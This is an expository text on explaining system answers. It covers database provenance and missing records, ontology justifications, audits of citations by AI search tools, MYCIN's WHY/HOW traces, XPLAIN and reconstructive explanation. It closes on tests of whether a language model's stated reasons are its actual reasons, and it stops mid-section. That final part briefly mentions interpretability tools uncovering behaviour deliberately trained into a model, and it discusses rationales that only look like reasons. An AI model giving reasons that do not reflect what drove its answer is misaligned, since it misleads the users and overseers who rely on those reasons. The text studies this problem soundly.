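Suppose a user asks whether anyone failed CIS531, and the system correctly answers "no". That answer rests on every grade for the course, because even if 29 out of 30 students passed, the remaining student might have failed. It also assumes that the table is complete, with a row for each student and no marks still to come.

Most database programs make this assumption. Gaasterland and colleagues describe the usual method, negation as failure, in which the program treats "Chris is not enrolled" as true if it can't prove that Chris is enrolled. This works well unless a record is missing. *QA2Explanation* (Shekarpour, Nadgeri and Singh, 2020) reports that a question-answering program called SINA could give the population of Germany but not of Canada, because the 2013 edition of its source, DBpedia, lacked the Canadian figure. Nobody would conclude that Canada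 has no population, but an administrator who asks whether a student has any failing grades can't tell whether the student has none or the record is incomplete. CO-OP's wording, "I don't know of any", is therefore more accurate than "there are none".

Ordinary provenance has no symbol for an absent fact. *Semiring Provenance for First-Order Model Checking* (2017) adds a second set of symbols, one for the absence of each fact. The "no" for CIS531 then becomes a single product of 30 factors, which state that John has no failing grade, that Martha has none, and so on through the class. The product has no plus sign, so there is no alternative derivation if one factor is wrong.

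A general statement can replace a long list of 30 grades: "No. All 30 students have final grades, and the lowest is a B minus." Gaasterland and colleagues use the term "intensional answer" for a short general statement that implies the detailed one. This reply also shows the user that it assumes the list of students is complete, so the user can dispute that assumption. An administrator who knows that 31 students enrolled will see the problem.

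Some "yes" answers depend partly on the absence of a record. If the university counts resits, the answer to "Did John fail?" depends on his C and on his having no better resit mark. Adding a resit record could then reverse the answer, which couldn't happen under a rule that considered only his original mark. A reply such as "Yes, he got a C and has no resit mark on file" shows both grounds.

### Explaining a missing answer

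Users also ask why something they expected is absent from a list. Meliou and colleagues give the example of someone who wonders why a favourite student isn't on the Dean's list. No stored record produced the student's absence, so there is no witness to show. They therefore consider records that could have been in the database but aren't. A missing record is a cause if adding it, alone or with other missing records, would put the student on the list.

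Suppose the list requires final grades in two courses, and the student has a good grade in one but the other is missing. Adding the missing grade would put her on the list, so its absence has a responsibility of 1. If both grades are missing, adding only one would not be enough, so each absence has a responsibility of 1/2. The formula is the same as before, except that k is now the number of records to add. The useful reply is "her grade in CIS531 hasn't come in", because the user can also tell from it whom to contact.

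Somebody has to decide which missing records are worth considering, because one could imagine any number of grades, prizes and courses that a database lacks, and most would make poor explanations. Meliou and colleagues take the candidate records as given. Missing records are also only one possible reason a student was left off a list. Her grades may all be there but be slightly too low, in which case the grade requirement kept her off, and the reply should state that requirement.

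### When the grounds are mostly rules

In the examples so far, one rule applied to many records. Some systems instead have many rules and few records. A medical terminology, for example, may contain hundreds of thousands of statements such as "every viral pneumonia is a lung disease", and the user wants to know why one term falls under another. Researchers often write such terminologies in description logics, a family of formal languages for defining categories and the relations between them. Each statement is called an axiom, and the collection is called an ontology.

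In this field, "justification" has a technical meaning. *Axiom Pinpointing* (Peñaloza, 2020) defines it as a minimal set of axioms that entails the conclusion, so removing any one of them breaks the entailment. This is the same idea as a minimal witness, except that the set can include general axioms as well as particular facts.

Peñaloza gives a simple method for finding one. Start with every axiom and go through them one at a time. If the conclusion still follows without an axiom, discard it, and otherwise keep it. In the CIS531 example, suppose that the program tests the statements in the order r, a, j, m:

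1. Without r, nothing shows that anyone failed, so it keeps r.
2. Without a, the conclusion still follows, so it discards a.
3. Without j, the conclusion still follows from Martha's grade, so it discards j.
4. Without m, nothing is left to show a failure, so it keeps m.

The result is {r, m}. If the program had tested m before j, it would have found {r, j} and named John instead of Martha. The user would not see that the choice was arbitrary, so a system that prints one justification should probably indicate when there are others. Otherwise, a user who disproves Martha's D might think the answer no longer holds.

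Finding every justification can take far longer, because there may be very many. If a conclusion depends on 20 steps in a row, and each step can be established in two independent ways, the conclusion has 2²⁰ justifications, or just over a million, because any combination works. Peñaloza gives a graph in which the number doubles with each step like this, so no algorithm can list them all quickly in every case. The task can be easier in practice. A program called PULi found all the justifications for each of the 5.4 million basic conclusions in SNOMED, a very large medical ontology.

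A short formula can describe more justifications than it would be practical to list. *Consequence-Based Axiom Pinpointing* (2018) gives an example in which a conclusion follows from axioms 1, 2 and 4, or from axioms 1, 3 and 4. The formula "1 and 4 and (2 or 3)" covers both, much as r·(j + m) covers both ways to show that somebody failed. For the 20-step conclusion, a formula of 20 brackets with two axioms in each would describe all million justifications on half a page.

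Even a minimal set of axioms can include details that the conclusion doesn't need. Suppose the university's axiom reads "anyone who gets a C or below in a graduate course fails it and loses their funding". The system doesn't need the part about funding to show that John failed. A laconic justification keeps only the parts of each axiom that the conclusion depends on, so John doesn't waste effort disputing a funding rule that has no effect on his result.

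### Documents cited by language models

A language model that answers from web pages or files can show its facts by citing them. Unlike a database, it usually has no exact calculation to trace. It writes a sentence and attaches a source, and nothing guarantees that the source contains what the sentence claims. Researchers therefore check the citations afterwards, with two measures:

- **Citation recall** is the share of the answer's statements that their cited sources fully support.
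- **Citation precision** is the share of the citations that support the statement they accompany.

Suppose that a student asks what happens after failing CIS531, and a model replies with four sentences:

| Sentence | Sources cited | What the sources contain |
|---|---|---|
| A C or below fails a graduate course. | Student handbook; department page | Both give this rule |
| You can retake the course once. | Student handbook; exam timetable | The handbook allows one retake; the timetable only lists dates |
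| The retake costs $400. | Fees page | The fee is $300 |
| The new grade replaces the old one. | None | |

The sources fully support the first two of the answer's four sentences, so recall is 2 out of 4, or 50%. Of the five citations, the two for the first sentence and the handbook citation for the second support what they're cited for, but the timetable and the fees page don't, so precision is 3 out of 5, or 60%.

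Precision and recall detect different faults. Deleting the useless timetable citation would raise precision to 75% and leave recall at 50%. Deleting the last sentence would raise recall to 67% without changing precision, but it would remove something the student may need to know. A model could score 100% on both by writing one obvious sentence with one good source, so the scores mean little unless someone also checks that the answer is useful.

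Sources sometimes support a sentence only together. If one page says that John got a C and another says that a C fails the course, neither page alone shows that he failed. A fair scoring rule counts both citations as correct, just as {r, j} needs both of its members. But precision is less strict than minimality in one respect, because it counts the department page in the table as a good citation even though the handbook already gives the rule.

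In the best-known early audit, from 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang had people check the citations of four search engines that wrote their own answers: Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people rated as more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations, probably because answers copied closely from their sources are accurate but read badly.

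Audits from 2025 found the same problem in later systems. In one, Kevin Wu and colleagues tested seven language models on 800 medical questions. Even for GPT-4o with web search, then a leading system, about 30% of statements weren't supported by its sources, and nearly half of answers contained at least one unsupported statement. In another, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked them to identify each article and link to it. The tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong. Newer models have since replaced all of these systems, so the percentages are poor estimates of how often citations fail today.

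### Three different faults

An unsupported statement can go wrong in several ways, and a single error rate lumps together problems that need different remedies.

The source may be missing, either because the model gives no citation, as in the sentence about the new grade, or because it gives a link that doesn't work. In the Tow Center's test, 154 of the 200 citations from the chatbot Grok 3 led to error pages. This fault is the easiest to notice, and a program can test links before the user sees them. The statement may still be true, so the remedy is to look for a source before deleting the statement.

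The source may exist but not support the statement. The fees page is real and covers the right subject, but it gives a different fee. A user who sees a plausible title and doesn't open the page will probably accept the $400. A person or another program has to compare the statement with the source, which is easier if the model quotes or highlights the relevant passage instead of citing a long document.

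The source may be wrong. If the handbook is two years old and the university has since abolished retakes, the second sentence in the table is false, but it still counts towards both recall and precision. Checking the sentence against the handbook wouldn't reveal the mistake. The user needs other information, such as the handbook's date or a second source that didn't copy from it. Database provenance has the same limit. The expression r·j + r·m shows which grades the answer used, but not whether somebody typed John's grade incorrectly.

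The user can check a statement against a correct source that fully supports it, even though that source may not be what led the model to make the statement.

### Pointing to the exact words

A citation tells the user where to look, and the user still has to work out how the passage answers the question. Lamm, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *QED*, designed a format that marks the connection. It has three parts, which they illustrate with the question "who wrote the film howl's moving castle?" and a Wikipedia passage about the film:

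1. **The sentence that contains the answer.** Here it says that *Howl's Moving Castle* is a 2004 Japanese animated film written and directed by Hayao Miyazaki.
2. **The phrases that refer to the same thing.** "The film howl's moving castle" in the question matches "Howl's Moving Castle" in the sentence.
3. **The step from the sentence to the answer.** If somebody wrote and directed a film, then that person wrote it.

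The second part catches a common mistake. The same passage says that Diana Wynne Jones wrote the novel on which Miyazaki based the film. The answer "Diana Wynne Jones" would come from a real sentence in the right document, but it would be wrong because it depends on matching the film to the novel. The match is often less obvious than a repeated title. In another example, the answer to a question about the University of Michigan's stadium comes from a sentence that begins "Its official capacity is", so the reader has to know what "its" refers to.

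The format allows only one supporting sentence, plus whatever context the reader needs to interpret it. When the researchers annotated questions that people had typed into Google, 77% of those with a correct short answer fitted the format. Most of the rest needed facts from several sentences, as a question about all the places a film was shot would.

Lamm and colleagues tested whether the marking helps people catch errors. They showed 354 untrained raters a question, a passage and a highlighted answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. They used 50 correct and 50 wrong answers from a question-answering model, and told the raters that the model was wrong about half the time. One group saw only the answer highlighted, a second also saw the supporting sentence highlighted, and a third saw the matching phrases marked as well.

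| What raters saw | Accuracy on all answers | On correct answers | On wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.5% | 90.4% | about 45% |
| Answer and sentence | 69.7% | 92.4% | 47.1% |
| Full QED marking | 70.2% | 90.6% | 49.7% |

(The 45% is calculated from the group's other two scores.) Highlighting the sentence and marking the matching phrases improved the detection of wrong answers by about five percentage points over no explanation. A statistical model that allowed for differences between raters and between questions gave good evidence that the effect was real. The evidence for highlighting the sentence alone was weaker. However, highlighting the sentence produced most of the gain in overall accuracy, and marking the matching phrases added only half a point.

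Part of the improvement may have come from raters becoming more suspicious of answers in general. Raters who saw the full marking called 70.5% of the answers correct, while those who saw no explanation called 73.1% correct. According to the statistical model, the marking also made raters slightly less accurate on answers that were right. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand to imitate a system that reasons in this way. A real system could mark the wrong phrases, and the study didn't test how raters would respond to such errors.

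The raters' biggest problem was accepting wrong answers, which the marking reduced only a little. They still accepted about half of the wrong answers when they were shown the sentence and the matching phrases and warned that half the answers were wrong.

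## Showing the reasoning of a rule-based system

A user can check every fact behind an answer and still miss a mistake in how the system reasoned from those facts to its conclusion. A physician using MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on infections, could confirm that the laboratory had found a rod-shaped organism without knowing why the program identified a particular bacterium. MYCIN's developers therefore let users see the program's rules as well as its facts. Most later explanation programs copied this method or tried to correct its flaws.

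### How MYCIN reasons

MYCIN's medical knowledge consists largely of rules such as Rule 009, which Scott and colleagues print both as computer code and in English. Under this rule, if an organism's gram stain (a dye test that sorts bacteria into two groups) is negative and its shape is round, there is "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)" that it is *Neisseria*. The .8 is a certainty factor, a number from -1 to 1 for how strongly the premises, if definitely true, support the conclusion. Negative numbers count against the conclusion. For example, a low protein level in the spinal fluid has a certainty factor of .7 for viral meningitis and -.5 for bacterial meningitis.

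MYCIN calculates with these numbers in three steps:

1. It rates a set of premises by the weakest one. If the gram stain is certain (1) but the round shape is only probable (.7), the set counts as .7.
2. It multiplies that by the rule's own factor. Rule 009 then gives *Neisseria* .7 × .8 = .56.
3. If two rules support the same conclusion with strengths x and y, it combines them as x + y(1 - x). One rule gives *E. coli* .4 as the cause of meningitis in a patient taking steroids, and another gives it .75 if the patient's white blood cell count is very low. Together they give .75 + .4 × .25 = .85.

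The third step treats the two rules as separate evidence. But both are based on the idea that bacteria already in the body can infect a patient with weakened defences, so that idea may be counted twice in the .85.

Clancey (1983) warns in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* that certainty factors, which look like probabilities, usually mix probability with a judgement about costs and benefits. The factor in a rule about causes also reflects how important it is to consider a diagnosis when choosing treatment, so a dangerous organism may have a higher number than its frequency justifies. A physician who thinks .8 is too high can't tell from the rule whether the expert who wrote it thought the organism was common or merely risky to miss.

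MYCIN uses its rules by backward chaining, which means that it starts from what it wants to know and works back to the facts:

1. It sets a goal, such as finding the identity of an organism.
2. It collects the rules that could conclude something about that goal and tries them in turn.
3. If a rule has a premise that MYCIN hasn't settled, that premise becomes a new goal, and the program repeats the process.
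4. If no rules bear on a goal, it asks the physician.

While it works, MYCIN stores these goals in a record called the history tree. For each goal, the record gives the number of any question it asked and the rules it tried. If a rule failed, the record also shows which premise was to blame. Part of the tree for one consultation looks like this:

- Identity of the organism (question 7; Rule 009 failed, Rule 003 succeeded)
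  - Gram stain (question 11)
  - Category of the organism (Rule 037 succeeded)
    - Acquired in hospital? (question 15)

Rule 009 failed because it needs a round organism and this one was a rod. (The published diagram blames the rule's first premise, the gram stain, but the transcript shows that the stain was negative, as the rule requires. The slip is easy to find because the record is so specific.)

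To print a rule in English, the program fills in templates. Programmers build every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, and each function has a template with blanks. The template for the function that draws a conclusion, for example, has blanks for the object, the attribute, the value, the certainty of the premises and the rule's certainty factor. For Rule 009, the program produces a sentence that gives the organism's identity as *Neisseria*, with a certainty factor of .8. A programmer who adds a rule doesn't have to write an explanation for it.

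The physician therefore reads a translation of the rule the program ran. The main alternative at the time was "canned text", which a programmer writes in advance and attaches to each part of a program. Swartout points out that if someone changes the code but forgets to change the text, the text will describe something the program no longer does.

### A question about a hospital infection

Scott and colleagues publish an exchange that begins with MYCIN's fifteenth question, whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the physician types four commands. WHY moves up the history tree from a question to the goal it serves, and HOW moves down from a conclusion to its grounds. MYCIN numbers each line of its replies, so the physician can type "HOW 1.3" to ask about the third line of the first reply.

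| Command | MYCIN's reply, in brief | What the physician can check |
|---|---|---|
| WHY | The answer will help determine the organism's category. MYCIN has established that the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative (able to live with or without oxygen). If the infection did not start in hospital, Rule 037 gives .8 for the enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes *E. coli*. | The three facts, against the laboratory report; the rule, against medical knowledge |
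| WHY | The category will help determine the organism's identity. The blood sample came from a sterile source. Rule 003 compares the organism with the known members of its category and gives .9 to any that match. | Whether something could have contaminated the sample; whether the comparison is a good way to identify an organism |
| HOW 1.3 | Rule 027 gave .8 for facultative and .2 for anaerobic (living without oxygen). | Whether .8 is good enough, or a laboratory test should settle the matter |
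| HOW 1.1 | The physician supplied the gram stain in answer to question 11. | Whether the physician typed it correctly |

The third reply shows that MYCIN had inferred "facultative" with a certainty of only .8. The first reply had listed it as already established, in the same way as the gram stain, which the physician had supplied. This lowers the certainty of every conclusion above it in the tree. If the other premises are certain, Rule 037 gives the category .8 × .8 = .64. If that is then the weakest premise of Rule 003, the identity gets .9 × .64, or about .58. A physician who typed only WHY would see .8 and .9, which are correct for the individual rules but not for the answer, and could easily think that the identification was much firmer than it was.

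WHY also lets physicians see how the program will use an answer before they give it. In an exchange that Clancey prints, MYCIN asks whether a patient, J. Smith, is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences against infection. By typing WHY three times, the physician learns that if the answer is "no", MYCIN will conclude with certainty 1 that Smith is not immunosuppressed and, from that, also with certainty 1, that Smith has not received steroids. It will therefore not apply the rule that links steroids to *E. coli* meningitis.

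Suppose Smith had taken steroids the month before, but the physician forgot this and answered "no" to question 23. MYCIN would never ask about steroids directly, but a physician who had read its replies would know that the question covered them. The physician could also find the mistake afterwards by asking whether MYCIN had considered steroids. MYCIN would name the rule that could have used them and the premise that failed, and two more questions would lead the physician back to the wrong answer.

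### What the rules leave out

Because the rules came from experts, they looked like good teaching material. Clancey built a tutoring program called GUIDON to teach medical students from them, and found that MYCIN's explanations could do surprisingly little for a student. He divides the missing knowledge into three kinds:

- **Strategy** is the plan for deciding what to consider first.
- **Structure** is the set of categories and relations that organise the subject, such as common and unusual causes of a disease.
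- **Support** is the reason behind a rule.

MYCIN can't explain its strategy because the order in which it works is often accidental. It tries the rules for a goal in numerical order, so it may ask about alcoholism (rule 535) before steroids (rule 543). If a student asked why alcoholism came first, the faithful answer would be that somebody had entered that rule earlier. In other cases, the person who wrote the rule had a good reason for the order, but MYCIN has no record of it. For example, when MYCIN applies the steroids rule, it checks "the infection is meningitis" before "the infection is bacterial" only because the rule lists them that way.

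*Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels) describes a successor called NEOMYCIN, which stores its strategy separately from its medical facts. *Explaining reasoning* (Southwick, 1991) gives an example of the resulting explanations. When a user asks why it matters whether a patient has been in hospital recently, NEOMYCIN replies that it is rounding out the diagnostic information by looking into the patient's medical history.

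MYCIN leaves out even basic structure, such as the fact that *E. coli* is a bacterium. Its rules also don't distinguish between premises that serve different purposes. One rule requires the patient to be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age condition is there only to keep the program from asking about a child's drinking, because MYCIN's experts assumed that children aren't alcoholics. Someone reading the rule in a trace could reasonably think that being over 17 was a risk factor.

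Bench-Capon and colleagues found a simple way to deal with this problem in logic programs. Their example is a rule that a man over 70 is old unless he is Tibetan (they suppose that Tibetans are exceptionally long-lived). An ordinary trace for John, who is 80, lists that he is a man, that his age is 80, that 80 is greater than 70, and that the program can't show he is Tibetan. In their version, the programmer adds one word to each condition to mark it as a class, a piece of data, a test or an exception. An explanation program can then tell the user that John is 80 and that men over 70 are old, and leave out the exception for Tibetans unless the user asks about it.

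The best-known example of missing support is MYCIN's rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to a child under eight. The rule doesn't give a reason, but Clancey sets out the causal chain behind it:

1. A young child takes tetracycline.
2. The drug binds to the child's growing bones, a process called chelation.
3. The child's teeth become permanently discoloured.
4. This is an undesirable change to the body.
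5. The physician should therefore not give the drug.

A physician who sees only the rule can only obey or ignore it, but knowing the reason lets the physician judge when it applies. If a child has a dangerous infection and no other drug will work, stained teeth may be an acceptable side effect. If the patient turns eight next week, the physician can see that the birthday makes little difference, because the teeth won't stop developing that day.

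The chain could be much longer. It doesn't explain how the drug binds to bone or which ions take part, and explaining those would soon require the theory of chemical bonds. Clancey's answer is to continue until the explanation reaches something the reader already understands. Most people are satisfied when it reaches black teeth, because they already know why those are undesirable.

Developers can't always get support knowledge by asking experts. Clancey found that physicians often couldn't explain why rules they believed and followed were correct, or gave reasons so slowly and tentatively that they clearly weren't recalling conscious steps. The reasons people give may also be false. Teachers long told medical students to think of bacteria "eating glucose" to help them remember that low glucose in the spinal fluid is a sign of bacterial meningitis. Research has discredited that explanation.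 It still helps students remember the rule, which is sound, but it would be a false justification for it.

Many rules don't need this kind of support. The reason for "if the patient is male, the patient is not pregnant" is obvious, and some rules follow from a definition. Clancey therefore concentrated on rules about causes, and wrote a program to explain MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis. The program connects each rule to a standard story of infection, in which an organism enters the body, travels to the site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For the rule that links alcoholism to the bacterium *Diplococcus*, it explains that alcoholics can inhale organisms from the mouth and throat into the lungs, and that their defences are weaker. The reader has to know the rest of the story, including that *Diplococcus* normally lives in the throat and can travel through the blood from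 the lungs to the brain's membranes.

Showing fewer of MYCIN's rules would not solve these problems because, as Southwick puts it, "shallow rules give shallow explanations". TEIRESIAS, a related program, could shorten a trace by leaving out rules with high certainty factors, but it could not add a reason that nobody had put into the system.

### Bookkeeping in the Digitalis Advisor

The Digitalis Advisor, which recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis, had the same gap and another fault as well. It worked through step-by-step procedures, and its explanations were close translations of the code. When a user reported that a patient had myxedema, a severe form of underactive thyroid, the program could afterwards list what it had done. Swartout prints the list, which comes to this:

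| What the program reported | Why the step was there |
|---|---|
| It asked whether the patient had myxedema, and the user confirmed it | To get a medical fact |
| It added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions" | Record keeping |
| It removed myxedema from the "degradable conditions" | Record keeping |
| It set the "factor of reduction due to myxedema" to 0.67 | To lower the dose |
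| It added myxedema to the "reasons of reduction" | Record keeping |

Three of the five steps only record the program's intermediate findings, which a physician would keep track of without thinking. The important step is the fourth, and even there the user has to guess that a "factor of reduction" means a smaller dose of digitalis. The list accurately describes what the program did, but it would probably confuse a physician more than it helped.

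The procedure for calcium was just as uninformative about medicine. If the patient's blood calcium was above 10, or the patient was getting calcium through a drip, the program set another factor to 0.75. Otherwise it set the factor to 1. The code contained nothing about the heart, because the program could calculate the right dose without that information. Swartout compares this to following a cake recipe successfully without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer knew why high calcium called for a lower dose and used that knowledge to write the code, but didn't record it where the program could find it.

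### XPLAIN's remedy

Swartout's solution was to have a second program write the advisor and record how it did so. The system, XPLAIN, starts with two collections of knowledge that the designer supplies.

The domain model contains facts about causes. High calcium, low potassium and digitalis itself increase the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm in which the heart stops pumping properly.

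The domain principles are general methods that don't mention any particular drug or disease. One of them, on drug toxicity, is that the physician should give less of a drug when the patient has a finding that causes the same dangerous effect as too much of the drug.

An automatic programmer then combines the two:

1. It starts with the goal "administer digitalis" and breaks this into smaller goals, one of which is to anticipate toxicity.
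2. It looks for a principle that achieves that goal and finds the one above.
3. It searches the domain model for findings that fit the principle. High calcium fits, because it can cause ventricular fibrillation and so can digitalis. Low potassium fits for the same reason.
4. It makes a copy of the method for each finding. One copy lowers the dose of digitalis if calcium is high and otherwise leaves it alone, and the other does the same for low potassium.
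5. It keeps breaking goals down until it reaches operations that are built into the system.

The programmer saves every step in a tree called the refinement structure. When a user types "why?", XPLAIN finds the current step in the tree. It states the goal above that step, translates the causal facts that matched the principle into English, and then states what it will do. XPLAIN generates the explanation from these stored steps and facts, so nobody has to write a sentence about calcium in advance.

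| System and question | Reply to "why?", in brief |
|---|---|
| Old Digitalis Advisor, asking for the calcium level | The program wants to begin therapy. To do that it has to check sensitivities, and it is now checking sensitivity due to calcium. |
| XPLAIN, asking for the potassium level | The program is anticipating digitalis toxicity. Low potassium increases automaticity, which may cause ventricular fibrillation, and so does digitalis. If potassium is low, the program will therefore lower the dose. |
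| XPLAIN, asking next for the calcium level | The program is anticipating digitalis toxicity. High calcium also increases automaticity, so the program will lower the dose if calcium is high, as it would for low potassium. |

The last reply is shorter because XPLAIN keeps track of what it has just explained to the user. The reply also leaves out record-keeping steps, which the designer labels in each principle and XPLAIN skips in explanations for medical staff.

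A physician can use the new replies to judge the advice. Someone who knows of a third condition that increases automaticity can ask whether the program allows for it, a question the old reply would never have prompted. But the new replies explain only why high calcium should lower the dose, not why it should lower it by a particular amount, which was apparently a quarter in the old program. A mistake in that number could still harm the patient.

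Writing down the reasons may also have improved the program's medical knowledge. The old advisor treated thyroid trouble and old age, like high calcium, as conditions that made patients more sensitive to digitalis. Swartout reports that his group came to think these first two tend to slow the kidneys' removal of the drug rather than make the heart react more strongly to it. A trace would hardly show the difference, since it labels both kinds of condition a "factor of reduction", but the difference matters when a program has to give the cause.

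### What Explainable Expert Systems cost to build

Swartout and his colleagues developed the idea into a general framework called Explainable Expert Systems, or EES. In *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, Neches, Swartout and Moore argue that the knowledge that goes into a system's design is useful both for explaining the system to users and for keeping it up to date. A programmer who can see why a rule is there is less likely to break it.

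Paris, in *Explainable Expert Systems*, describes a trial system that suggests improvements to programs written in the language Lisp. One suggestion is to replace the command "setq" with "setf". Both store a value, but setq can store it only in a variable with a simple name, while setf can also store it inside a larger structure. A conventional expert system would need just one rule, "replace setq with setf". The EES version works out the suggestion for itself:

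1. The user wants a program that is easier to maintain.
2. A general plan for improving any quality of a program is to apply changes that enhance that quality.
3. By definition, a change enhances maintainability if the new command has a more general use than the old one.
4. The change from setq to setf fits this definition.

If the user asks why, the system replies that the change makes the program easier to maintain. If the user asks why again, it explains that setf has the more general use. MYCIN would have answered the second question by moving up to the next goal and explaining why it was trying to make the program maintainable. Most people who ask a second "why?" are asking about the last thing they heard, and EES can identify that because it also keeps a record of its own explanations.

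Paris concedes that some programmers don't believe setf makes code easier to maintain. The longer account is most useful to them because it includes the step they disagree with, the third, which is the assumption that a more general command is easier to maintain. If they saw only the rule, they couldn't tell which step to dispute.

The designers had to supply far more than one rule to get this far. Paris lists eleven facts from the domain model, including what a storage location is and what counts as a transformation, and the system also needs general plans and ways to reword goals that no plan fits. Many of these serve other suggestions too, so each suggestion takes less work to add as the system grows. The team still called it "a daunting task" to capture all the reasoning behind a system's design, and limited itself to the parts that mattered most for explanation.

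*Requirements for an expert system explanation facility* (Moore and Paris, 1991) reports that developers had also used EES to build systems for diagnosing faults in a space station and in computer networks, and for advising physicians in a cardiac intensive care unit. The developers could reuse many of their explanation strategies, but each new subject still needed its own domain model.

Few other developers seem to have thought this worth the effort. Lacave and Diez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, found that real applications seldom used the research on explanation, and that most expert systems of the time gave even poorer explanations than MYCIN had. Southwick attributes this partly to the general-purpose kits that companies sold for building expert systems, which had no place to record the extra knowledge that better explanations need. The kits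 offered minor variations on WHY and HOW because those commands needed only the rules.

### A separate line of reasoning for the user

Swartout, Paris and their colleagues kept the explanation tied to the knowledge that produced the advice. Wick and Thompson (1992), in *Reconstructive expert system explanation*, proposed loosening that connection. They argued that existing explanations were little more than traces of detailed steps, much better suited to the engineers who maintained a system than to its users. Gilbert had reached a similar view of edited traces. Wick (1994), in *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, thought even XPLAIN's "excellent" explanations seemed best suited to engineers.

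In reconstructive explanation, one program solves the problem and another works out how to explain the solution. Lacave and Diez describe how this works in Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX:

1. The expert system produces clues about how it reached its conclusion.
2. A filter decides which of the clues to pass on.
3. The explanation program uses its own knowledge of the subject to build a line of reasoning that fits those clues and supports the conclusion.
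4. Another component translates the result into English.

A reconstructed explanation may include steps that the expert system never took and leave out many that it did. In an example adapted from Southwick, a car-repair program concludes that a clogged fuel filter stopped an engine. Its trace shows that the driver reported spluttering and that a rule links spluttering to the filter. The reconstructed explanation could instead be that a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburettor, so the engine stops. The driver then learns how the fault works, which the rule alone doesn't show. A program with hundreds of obscure rules could produce an equally simple explanation.

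But the simple account can hide a mistake. Suppose the engine never spluttered, and the driver reported that it had by picking the wrong item from a menu. Clogged filters do stop engines, so the explanation still sounds right. The driver replaces the filter, and the car still won't start. The trace would have exposed the mistake, because its first line records that the engine spluttered.

This is why Moore and Paris list fidelity first among their requirements. They hold that users can trust an explanation only if it accurately reflects the system's knowledge and reasoning, so a program should generate it from the same knowledge it used to solve the problem. They aim this requirement mainly at text that programmers write in advance, but it also rules out a line of reasoning that draws on knowledge separate from what the program used. An EES explanation can also be wrong, since a false fact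 in the domain model will lead to both bad advice and a bad explanation, but the user then has a chance to see the false fact.

Wick defends reconstruction first by pointing out that human experts do it too. They remember only part of how they solved a problem and, when asked, fill in the rest from textbooks and other knowledge. He suggests that this freedom may be part of why people explain things so well. He also argues that reconstruction can expose errors. Most people have described a problem to a colleague and noticed something they had missed. Similarly, a program that looks for a second way to justify a rule may find exceptions to it, and it could assign more confidence to a conclusion that several methods support.

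The comparison with human experts is good evidence that reconstructed explanations can be clear, but it doesn't show that they are safe. An expert who fills gaps from a textbook can also give a convincing account of a wrong decision. The argument about exposing errors is stronger, but Wick offers it as a possibility and reports no test. An explanation program that only has to find a sound route to "clogged filter" will find one, because clogged filters do stop engines. It will expose the driver's mistake only if it also checks its explanation against other facts about the car, such as a silent starter motor, and warns the driver of any conflict instead of looking for a neater explanation.

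Wick reports that researchers at workshops in 1988 and 1990 argued heatedly over whether explanation should be a task in its own right, and that most participants at a 1993 workshop accepted that it should. A designer who agrees with them can still remove much of the danger with little effort, by starting the reconstructed account with a list of the facts the expert system used. In the car example, adding the line "You reported that the engine spluttered" would give the driver a chance to spot the mistake before buying a filter.

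## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its actual reasons

MYCIN could print the rule behind a conclusion because somebody had stored that rule as a separate item. A language model doesn't store rules this way. It turns the text so far into numbers, performs billions of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next word. Then it picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. If it answers "Yes" to "Did John fail physics?", it has no separate rule "below a C fails" to print. Whatever it learned about pass marks in training is spread across its weights, the fixed numbers used in the calculation.

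Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, point out that a programmer can print a complete record of a neural network's calculation, including every weight and activation (intermediate result), but that nobody could make use of the printout. Researchers have built tools that translate activations into words, and these have helped to uncover behaviour that somebody deliberately trained into a model. The tools have done less well with ordinary behaviour. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, gave an AI predictor a transcript and asked whether a particular change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. The predictor did no better with the output of any of the three tools they tried than with the transcript alone. The output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost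 never stated that one caused the other.

The usual alternative is to ask the model for its reasons. The model generates them the same way it generates any other text, so they may describe what led to the answer or only resemble what a person would say in the same situation.

### Reasons before the answer and reasons after it

A model can give its reasons before or after its answer. In a chain of thought, it writes the reasons first: "The pass mark is a C. John got a D. So the answer is yes." The reasons become part of the text from which the model calculates its answer, so they can affect it. In an after-the-fact rationale, the model writes "Yes" first and then the reasons. These reasons can't have affected the answer, but they may still correctly describe what did.

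In *The Probabilities Also Matter*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Explanatory faithfulness means that the stated reasons reflect how the model decides, whether they come before or after the answer. Causal faithfulness means that the answer depends on the reasoning text, which is possible only if the reasoning comes before the answer.

Writing the reasons first doesn't guarantee either kind. A "yes" may be almost certain before the model writes its first sentence, and the chain of thought may then be a rationale for that answer even though it comes first. Researchers can't detect this by reading the text, so they change something and observe the effect on the answer.

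### Inserting a word

In 2023, Pepa Atanasova and colleagues published a simple test for explanations:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Insert a random adjective or adverb into the question, and ask again in a new session.
3. If the answer changes, the inserted word must have mattered. Check whether the new explanation mentions it.

*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) gives two examples from the model Qwen2.5-72B, which had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In the first example, a teacher warns her students to be quiet in a museum, and in the second sentence she is trying to let the class enjoy a field trip. The model answered "neither". When the researchers added "exultantly" before "enjoy", it switched to "contradicts" and explained that being quiet is at odds with exultant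 enjoyment. This explanation, which cites the added word, passes the test.

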